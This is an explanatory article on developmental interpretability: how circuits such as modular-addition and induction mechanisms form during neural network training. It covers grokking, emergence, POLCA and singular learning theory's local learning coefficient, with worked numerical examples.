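# Explaining how mechanisms form in neural networks during training

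## The problem and the concepts it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside a neural network to explain what the network does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, starts from the fact that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Most research in the field works backwards from a trained network. A smaller body of work studies training itself, to find out when internal mechanisms appear and what in the data or the network produces them.

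### What happens in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Small research models have a few million of them, and large commercial models have billions or more. Training starts with random parameter values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss, a score of how badly the network is doing. A language model reads text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The loss curve that researchers usually plot shows the average over many tokens.

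Gradient descent is the rule for changing the parameters. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and each training step moves every parameter a little the opposite way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write one step as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the parameters at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. One can picture the loss as a surface over all possible parameter settings, the loss landscape, and training as a path that mostly runs downhill. Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this process is hidden, since an experimenter can record every parameter and every loss value. The difficulty, on their account, is complexity: a huge number of parameters change at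 once and affect one another. In practice researchers save checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at chosen moments, and whatever happens between two checkpoints leaves no direct trace.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and revises it through a stack of layers. Attention heads in each layer move information from earlier tokens to the current one, while other parts process each token's numbers separately. A mechanism, or circuit, is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, to favour "are" over "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", the network has to carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position where it predicts the verb. An attention head that does this, together with the parts that use the information to raise the probability of "are", would be a mechanism.

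### The open problem

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on how such mechanisms form. The review, by 29 researchers, appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. It raises the topic in three places rather than as a single problem: in discussing how to predict what a network will be able to do, in discussing how to divide a network into parts, and in its conclusion, which calls for better techniques for understanding how mechanisms evolve during training.

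They say that to make predictions, researchers must be able to describe "the dynamic changes in the mechanistic structure of networks" over the whole course of learning. Better ways of splitting up a network, or of describing what each component does, will not be enough. They add that researchers may want to link the emergence of capabilities to specific properties of the training data.

Sharkey and colleagues are more tentative about how to divide networks into parts. Neurons and attention heads are not natural divisions. Sparse dictionary learning, a popular alternative, re-describes the network's internal activity in terms of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time, but the features depend heavily on the data that researchers use to find them. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a developmental view might do better. They do not explain how, but one natural reading is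 that parts which form together, at a different time from the rest, probably belong together. They also look to theories of why networks generalise, that is, why they do well on examples outside the training set. In their judgement, none of these theories, including singular learning theory, had produced mathematical objects that interpretability researchers could easily use, or had been successfully connected to interpretability.

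The most practical reason to explain how mechanisms form is to get early warning of new capabilities. These can surprise the people who build a system, and Sharkey and colleagues argue that better forecasts would give companies and governments time to prepare. Behavioural tests can miss a capability even after it has formed. Their review cites evidence that fine-tuning, a further round of training on narrower material, can mask a capability that simple changes then bring back.

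Developers would also like to choose training data that will produce the network they want, instead of training first and testing afterwards. The AI company Anthropic found that one kind of alignment training, meant to make a model behave as intended, lowered misbehaviour on the tests it was tracking but not on separate audits. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, helped even though these texts looked nothing like the tests. Scores alone do not explain the difference. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment as one of the company's current needs that interpretability should serve.

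Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism* gave a more theoretical reason. A structure in a finished network may be left over from earlier in training, so a researcher who looks only at the finished network can wrongly assume that the network needs it. Biologists distrust the same inference because an organism can carry features that helped an ancestor and now do little. Ranadive and colleagues described a likely case in image classifiers in 2023. Some neurons respond mainly to one class of image, and removing them from a trained network does little harm. The researchers found that these neurons appear in the first few passes through the data and then become rarer. Suppressing them early damaged training badly, while suppressing them late had little effect on final accuracy. Someone who examined only the finished network would have missed this early role, whether they judged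 the neurons important because they are easy to interpret or useless because the network works without them.

### How a smooth curve can hide sudden changes

The loss curve is smooth for most of training, even though individual mechanisms may form at particular moments. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They suppose that a network learns discrete pieces, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. A few quanta help on many tokens and many help only rarely, with frequencies that follow a power law. The network acquires them roughly in order of usefulness. In this model, the average loss falls smoothly even though the network acquires each quantum abruptly.

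As an invented example, suppose each token needs exactly one skill, and the loss on a token is 4 before the network has that skill and 1 afterwards. Suppose also that a share 1/(k(k+1)) of all tokens need skill k, so half need the first skill, a sixth the second, and a twelfth the third. The shares add up to 1. Once the network has the first n skills, the share of tokens whose skill it lacks is 1/(n+1), so the average loss is 1 + 3/(n+1).

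| Skills learned | Average loss | Fall in the average due to the latest skill | Fall on the tokens that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 3 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 0.027 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 0.0003 | 3 |

A network learns its hundredth skill as suddenly as its first, but only the most widely useful skills produce a visible step in a plot of the average.

This arithmetic shows that many sudden changes can produce a smooth average, but thousands of gradual improvements would add up to the same curve. Michaud and colleagues found that as models grew, the loss fell sharply on some tokens and gradually on others. They interpreted the latter as "polygenic" tokens, which draw on several quanta at once. This interpretation is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis compatible with both patterns, so the losses on individual tokens cannot show whether real networks learn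 through sudden changes.

### Whether the metric creates the jump

A dispute about larger models raises the opposite worry, that a smooth process can look sudden. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models scored near chance and models above some size did much better. They called such abilities emergent because no one could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

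Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability are often created by the scoring. Suppose an arithmetic problem has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it earns credit with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Schaeffer and his colleagues reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large set of tests, appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. When they rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family with partial credit, the improvement looked gradual.

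That is a strong objection to treating a jump in a test score as an abrupt change in the network. But abrupt changes may still happen for other reasons, and some later evidence suggests that they do. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that models performed at chance on certain tasks until their loss on general text fell below a threshold, and the pattern persisted under continuous metrics. Sharkey and colleagues point to experiments on synthetic data in which new capabilities coincided with abrupt changes in the path of the parameters, which no choice of test score could produce. The original dispute also concerns finished models of different sizes, whereas explaining how a mechanism forms requires following one network through training, where researchers can measure much more finely.

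Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, track a separate loss curve for each token. Because a single token may depend on several skills, they also split each curve by the direction in which the parameters moved. They call this method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA).

At a series of checkpoints they look for the directions in parameter space along which the loss surface curves most strongly, skipping directions they already have. (Mathematically, these are the top eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.) For each token x and direction b, they estimate how much of the change in that token's loss came from movement along b:

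⟨b, ∇L(x; θ(t))⟩ × ⟨b, θ(t+1) − θ(t)⟩ + a correction for curvature

The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is the distance the parameters moved along b. Adding up their product over training gives each token one curve per direction. A clustering algorithm then groups tokens whose curves along one direction have similar shapes, on the assumption that tokens that improve together rely on the same skill.

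The cleanest test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some digits of the answer require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering by ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but missed carrying. In the cluster richest in carries, only 51% of the tokens involved one, compared with 97% for POLCA and 79% for an older method that assigns loss changes to individual parameters. The researchers also counted "hidden breakthroughs", which are clusters whose curves accelerated most after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. These made up 35.5% of the POLCA clusters and none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. One such cluster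 contained predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

Loss has no pass/fail threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced these results, but other choices in the method may have contributed. Even a gradual curve has a point where it accelerates most, so the 35.5% figure is evidence of when clusters changed but little evidence of how abruptly they did. For each direction, the researchers also dropped the tokens whose loss along it rose. On average, these were nearly half the tokens in the arithmetic experiment and more than half in the English one. A token's loss can also drop sharply along one direction while its total loss declines smoothly. Calling that drop a breakthrough assumes that directions of high curvature correspond to skills. The carrying result supports this assumption in one small model, and Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice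 of directions as an open question. Their method finds a group of tokens and a direction in parameter space, but it does not identify the connected parts of the network that do the carrying.

### Three kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about how mechanisms form comes from three kinds of work. Some researchers start from a mechanism they already understand in a finished network and measure it at earlier checkpoints. They have done this for induction heads, which continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and for grokking, in which a network handles unseen examples only long after fitting its training examples. Others use measurements from singular learning theory to look for stages in training without choosing a mechanism beforehand. A third group changes the training data or the network to see what forms differently, or estimates the effect of such a change with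 tools such as influence functions.

For every result in this work, we can ask whether it describes a change, detects it, predicts it or shows its cause. A description covers what changed inside the network and in what order. A method detects a change if it finds it without researchers specifying in advance what to look for, as POLCA did with carrying. Predicting a change means forecasting it from measurements available before it happens. Showing a cause requires an intervention, in which researchers alter the suspected cause, hold the rest of the training fixed, and find that the mechanism forms earlier, later, differently or not at all.

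## Grokking and induction heads traced back through checkpoints

The most complete example of tracing a mechanism back through training is modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks like this. Accuracy on unseen examples stayed poor for thousands of steps, then rose abruptly.

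### How a small transformer adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and every training step used the whole set. They also applied weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero and so penalises solutions that need large parameters.

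The network places the numbers round a circle and adds them by adding angles:

1. It turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. The attention heads and the layer of neurons after them combine these values through two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
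3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies. The total is the candidate's logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, which is 1. With k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The identities give 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 and −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78, which are the cosine and sine of one seventh of a turn, where 8 and 1 both sit. The candidates then score as follows:

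| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

The second frequency widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency lets some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. For example, an answer off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35. The network used five key frequencies.

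Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. When they kept only the key frequencies in its outputs, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they instead removed the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the key sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### Three phases behind one jump

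Knowing the algorithm let the researchers define two progress measures, which track how far the mechanism has formed. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the outputs, and it falls as the addition circuit starts to work. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit.

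| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 steps, while the ordinary loss curves showed almost no sign of it. The jump came afterwards, as the network lost the memorised solution that had been interfering with its answers on unseen pairs. Four more runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. Memorisation ended at around step 1,400 in all of them, but the later phases came at different times and the networks ended up using different frequencies.

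Nanda and colleagues also varied the training conditions, which gives some evidence about causes. Their networks never grokked without weight decay or another form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler or more robust solutions). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking in some settings. When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised without a delay.

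### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Even at perfect accuracy, a network can lower its loss by making the right logits larger, but this usually takes larger parameters, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller parameters overall. The network learns the memorising circuit first because it is quicker to learn, then gradually shifts towards the generalising circuit because it is more efficient.

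Each additional training example increases the size of the weights needed for memorising, while the addition rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Varma and colleagues inferred that the two circuits must be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and that a network that had generalised should stop generalising if it was trained further on fewer examples than that. They trained networks until they generalised, then continued on a subset of the same examples. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero, which they called ungrokking. The strength of the weight decay made almost no difference, also as predicted. Ungrokking is good evidence for the theory because the prediction was surprising, and because they only removed examples, so the network had nothing new to learn that could have overwritten the old skill.

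The researchers also looked for semi-grokking, in which evenly matched circuits both contribute to the output and accuracy levels off at an intermediate value. At least 6 of 200 runs near the critical size showed it clearly. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, so it is weaker evidence for the theory than a result it required.

Other researchers have seen networks grok without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suspect that gradient descent alone has an effect similar to that of weight decay. They also do not explain why networks learn the general circuit more slowly.

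A further puzzle is what keeps the network changing once it fits the training data. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trace it to the small error that weight decay leaves behind. Their theory uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records how strongly parameter changes can move the network's outputs in each direction. If the kernel stays fixed, the network is only reweighting features it already has. If the kernel changes, the network is learning new ones. For a fixed kernel, they prove that the share of the target left unlearned in a given direction is

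d / (s + d)

where s is the kernel's strength in that direction and d is proportional to the weight decay. If s is nine times d, a tenth of the target remains; if the two are equal, half does. The largest relative errors are thus in directions that the current features represent poorly, and in their model these errors strengthen the kernel in the directions the task needs.

The theory implies that the delay before generalisation is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and weight decay, at least while the decay is weak. The researchers found this pattern across 7,560 combinations of the two settings in a simple network, and again in a transformer. They note that models with fixed features can produce the same timing, so the timing alone cannot show that feature learning causes grokking. The kernel provides more direct support, because after training accuracy had levelled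 off it kept developing the wave patterns needed for modular addition. The proof applies to networks trained on squared error in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It does not cover the transformer or the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separate a network's internal representation from the final layer that turns it into an answer. On modular addition and two other tasks, the representation improved slowly but continuously before grokking, while the final layer adapted faster and favoured the training examples. This fits gradual circuit formation better than a sudden switch from fixed features to learned ones. They also re-examined a reported case of grokking on handwritten digits and found that unusual training settings had damaged the representation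 early on, and that the apparent delay was largely an artefact of the final layer.

Researchers sometimes measure a network at the moment of grokking and treat the result as a property of the final circuit. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) audits this practice by tracking effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions that the network's representation of its inputs uses. The rank at grokking overstated the final value by a factor of three to five in simple networks and 1.3 to 1.5 in a transformer. Two training settings had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking, but after long training one was still at 42 while the other had fallen to 12. In the simple networks, compression came at least 10,000 steps after generalisation. These results suggest that tidying up can continue long after the test score stops changing, but they do not undermine restricted loss, which researchers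 measure throughout training.

### Induction heads in language models

The best-studied mechanism in language models is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in different layers. In the text A B C A B, where each letter is a token, a previous-token head in an early layer records at each position which token came before it, so the position of C carries the information "preceded by B". At the final B, an induction head in a later layer matches the current token against these records, attends to C, and raises the probability that C comes next. The circuit works for any tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training.

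Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed these heads through the training of 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning, the ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text, with a simple score:

in-context learning score = loss at token 500 − loss at token 50

averaged over many texts. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. In models with more than one layer, the gap between the two losses stayed below 0.15 until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4, where it remained. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as it does early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the average loss showed a visible bump.

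Losses on individual tokens fit the explanation. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". A general improvement in language skill would not easily explain this decline.

The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong only for small models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models destroyed almost all their in-context learning. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, never gained much of this ability unless their architecture was altered to let a single layer do both steps. Olsson and colleagues had no removal experiments for the largest models and relied mainly on the fact that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context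 learning improved. They acknowledge that both changes could have another cause, such as the models learning to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several.

The timing is also coarse for the large models, which had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, spaced at doubling intervals. In four of the six, neighbouring checkpoints fell at about 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so a change that took most of that interval would look the same as one that took a small part of it. The small models had 200 checkpoints each, and in them the change was concentrated in a short stretch.

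### Smooth parts and a sudden whole

Even a change that is abrupt at fine resolution may have gradual causes. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) gave a two-layer transformer two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one of the two characters without its label. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network could succeed only by copying the label from the context. Its accuracy stayed for a while at 50%, which it could reach by picking one of the two labels in the context, and then rose quickly to 99.99%.

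The heads appeared along with this jump. But when the researchers held selected activity inside the network fixed throughout training, they identified three smaller parts that developed smoothly and interacted to produce the jump. One of them copies the label to the output, a step that earlier work had mostly assumed to be easy.

Suppose, for example, that a circuit's output is the product of the strengths of its three parts. As each strength rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the output goes from 0.01 to 0.13 to 0.51. This resembles the all-or-nothing scoring of five-digit answers, except that the multiplication happens inside the network, so no choice of metric can remove it. Growth in one part also speeds up growth in the others, because the gradient on each part is proportional to the product of the other two strengths. Whether the mechanism formed "suddenly" therefore depends on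 whether one measures the whole circuit or its parts.

Singh and colleagues also found that the network forms more induction heads than it needs. All eight heads in the second layer showed some induction behaviour. The strongest reached 98% accuracy on its own, but removing it lowered the network's accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads together made up for it. When they trained networks with just one of the eight heads active, every network learned the task, but later. The extra heads apparently speed up learning, though someone who removed heads one at a time from the finished network would conclude that most of them do nothing.

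### Mechanisms that move or change

A mechanism can stay the same even as the parts that carry it out change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied circuits in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they searched each checkpoint for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

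Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion training tokens. The heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned the task. Some heads later weakened or stopped performing their role, but others took over, performance held up, and the overall algorithm stayed the same. A researcher who tracks only one head could therefore wrongly conclude that the mechanism is disappearing.

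Heads may also change what they do. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. They found that many function vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and that learning a task from a few examples depends mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models. This weakens the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning, though Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit of context across all kinds of text, while Yin and Steinhardt tested specific tasks.

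Researchers can track learned features instead of choosing a mechanism in advance. Xuyang Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted a single dictionary of features to several checkpoints at once to follow each feature through training. Most features began to form around one point, and more complex ones emerged later. Yang Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, fitted a linked series of dictionaries and found that the direction representing a feature drifts during training. This approach covers far more of the network than a search for one known circuit, but a list of features does not explain how the network computes with them.

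### What tracing back can miss

Nanda and colleagues could compute their progress measures only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network, which took a lot of manual work. They mention a version that tries all 56 distinct frequencies, so it can be used without knowing in advance which ones a particular network will use, but it still assumes that the network will use frequencies. Any search that starts from the final mechanism will also miss temporary ones, like the image-classifier neurons that mattered early in training and then became rare.

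Grokking also depends on conditions that language-model training mostly lacks. Networks that grok see a small set of examples repeatedly, whereas the models that Olsson and colleagues studied never saw the same data twice. Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by training a two-layer transformer to predict repeated sequences, which it does by forming induction heads. With fresh data at every step, the loss still dropped sharply, but performance on training and unseen sequences improved together. With only 512 examples, the network memorised first and generalised later. The long delay therefore comes from limited data, but the circuit forms sharply even without that limit. This makes modular addition a better guide to how circuits form than to how long a language model might contain one before its test score improves. Even in modular addition, where restricted loss began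 falling thousands of steps before the jump in test performance, the researchers had no threshold for predicting when the jump would come.

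## Detecting and predicting stages of learning

Some researchers look for stages of learning by measuring the shape of the loss landscape around each checkpoint, which they can do without first working out the network's algorithm. Their main tool comes from singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian learning by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. The research programme that applies SLT to neural network training is called developmental interpretability.

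Much of this work comes from Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023. In 2026 its researchers joined others from the UK AI Security Institute to found Sequent, a nonprofit now called Resolution. Resolution thinks researchers might be able to use SLT to determine when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour, but not what that behaviour should be.

### Measuring how complex a solution is

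Classical statistics usually assumes that different parameter settings give different functions, so the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single best setting at the bottom. Neural networks break this assumption. If a tiny network computes f(x) = abx and the right function is 6x, then a = 2 and b = 3 works, and so does any other pair whose product is 6. The best settings form a curve, and moving along it doesn't change the function. Models like this are called singular. In larger networks, redundant neurons and unused parts create many directions in which the parameters can move without changing the function.

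The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of this freedom a solution has. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. (Some solutions add a logarithmic factor.) With a single parameter w and a best value of 0, the volume is just the length of an interval:

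| Loss | Interval within ε | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −ε^(1/2) to ε^(1/2) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4) | 0.63 | 0.20 | 1/4 |

The w⁴ valley has a flatter floor, so its interval shrinks more slowly. Each time ε halves, the volume shrinks by a factor of 2^λ, so specifying a good enough setting takes λ more bits. This is why researchers treat the LLC as a measure of complexity. Every ordinary bowl-shaped direction adds 1/2 to it, and a completely flat direction adds nothing.

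### How complexity can produce a sudden change

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one parameter setting. It keeps a posterior, a probability distribution over all settings given the data. After n examples, most of the posterior sits around the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

F = n × loss + LLC × log n

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows faster than log n, a more accurate but more complex solution can lose at first and win later. Suppose its loss is lower by 0.01 and its LLC is higher by 5:

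| Examples (n) | Cost of the simpler solution's errors (0.01n) | Cost of the other's complexity (5 log n) | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 34.5 | overwhelmingly for the simpler |
| 4,000 | 40 | 41.5 | 4 to 1 for the simpler |
| 4,400 | 44 | 41.9 | 8 to 1 for the more complex |
| 10,000 | 100 | 46.1 | overwhelmingly for the more complex |

The balance tips at about n = 4,200, and the switch is sharp because the odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy.

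This is a phase transition in the strict Bayesian sense, a switch in the posterior as the amount of data grows. A network in training instead follows one path through parameter space over time. Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who proposed applying SLT to AI alignment, concedes that the link between Bayesian transitions and transitions during training is "not obvious".

No one can compute the LLC of a real network exactly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint, they take many gradient steps with random noise added, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards the start. They then compute

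estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint)

where β controls how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. In a flat region the sampler easily finds other settings with low loss, so the estimate is low. In the one-parameter examples, without the penalty, the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for w² and 1/(4nβ) for w⁴, so the formula returns exactly 1/2 and 1/4.

### Stages in two small transformers

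Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the LLC while training two networks. The first was a language model (LM) with about 3 million parameters and two layers of attention heads. The second was a linear regression model (LR) with about 50,000 parameters, trained to predict the next output of a linear rule from example inputs and noisy outputs. The rule changed with every sequence, so the network had to infer it from the examples. The researchers smoothed each LLC curve, marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for changes within each stage.

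| Stage | Steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions; learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form; in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | from 17,000 | Nothing significant found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
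| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3, LR4 | 40,000–126,000; 126,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights collapse to zero |
| LR5 | from 320,000 | Nothing significant found |

The LLC mostly rose, as in the free-energy example, but it fell during LM3, LR3 and LR4. In the regression model, part of the fall probably occurred because the collapsing weights left the output insensitive to many other parameters. The fall in LM3 has no clear explanation. A lower LLC at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full theory of these simplifying stages an open problem.

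The induction circuit is a useful check on the method because earlier work had already described it. The LLC curve separated the stage in which previous-token heads appeared from the one in which induction heads completed the circuit. But this match is weak evidence. Previous-token attention kept rising through LM4, and because the stages cover all of training, any change has to fall inside one of them. The stronger evidence is that training runs from other random starting points divided into similar stages, and that standard measures of curvature showed no clear boundaries in the regression model. The researchers did not alter the loss landscape to see whether the mechanisms changed, so the results do not show that its geometry causes the stages.

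### Measuring one attention head at a time

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of individual attention heads, because a single number for the whole network cannot show where a change happens. To do this, they varied the parameters of one head while holding the rest of the network fixed. They also replaced the training text with other data to see which kinds of pattern a head had learned.

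In the same type of two-layer language model, the curves for different heads started out alike and then diverged. Grouping the heads by the shape of their curves matched the types that the researchers had assigned from the heads' behaviour: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which memorise common sequences of tokens, sometimes with gaps. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC had memorised more of these sequences. The two induction heads had nearly the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. When they removed it, the model's predictions that worsened most did tend to involve punctuation and special characters.

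They also used the refined LLC to find a circuit that no one had described. To isolate simple sequences, they measured the LLC on text generated by a one-layer model, which can learn only those. From LM3 onwards, this LLC fell for the multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second. This suggested that the first-layer heads were forgetting simple sequences and starting to supply information to the second layer.

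They tested the idea on a second-layer head that helps close brackets. Disrupting only the signal from the first-layer multigram heads to this head raised the loss on nested brackets, and the effect appeared at the expected point in training. By the end of training, the same disruption had little effect on brackets that were not nested. In Daniel Filan's 2024 interview, *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland said that other techniques could probably group the heads too, and that the team still did not fully understand the model. They used the LLC to find where and when to look, but needed ordinary interpretability methods to find out what the heads were doing. Even so, this is better evidence of detection than the stages above, because nobody was looking for this circuit beforehand.

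### Whether the theory fits real training

SLT describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas developers train networks by gradient descent. Hoogland and colleagues call the connection between the two an analogy. Their main support for it is a 2023 experiment by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent, the networks switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the same time. That makes the analogy reasonable for small networks, but nobody has shown that it holds for large ones.

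The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss, and a network partway through training is probably not at one. Estimates also depend on the step size, the noise and the strength of the pull towards the checkpoint, though Hoogland and colleagues found that a strong enough pull gave stable estimates throughout training. Estimates have also been accurate in some models whose true LLC is known. For transformers the true value is unknown, and Wang and colleagues trust the ordering of their estimates but not their values. Sampling also adds compute, since it needs a separate run of gradient steps for each checkpoint and, in the refined version, for each head at each checkpoint.

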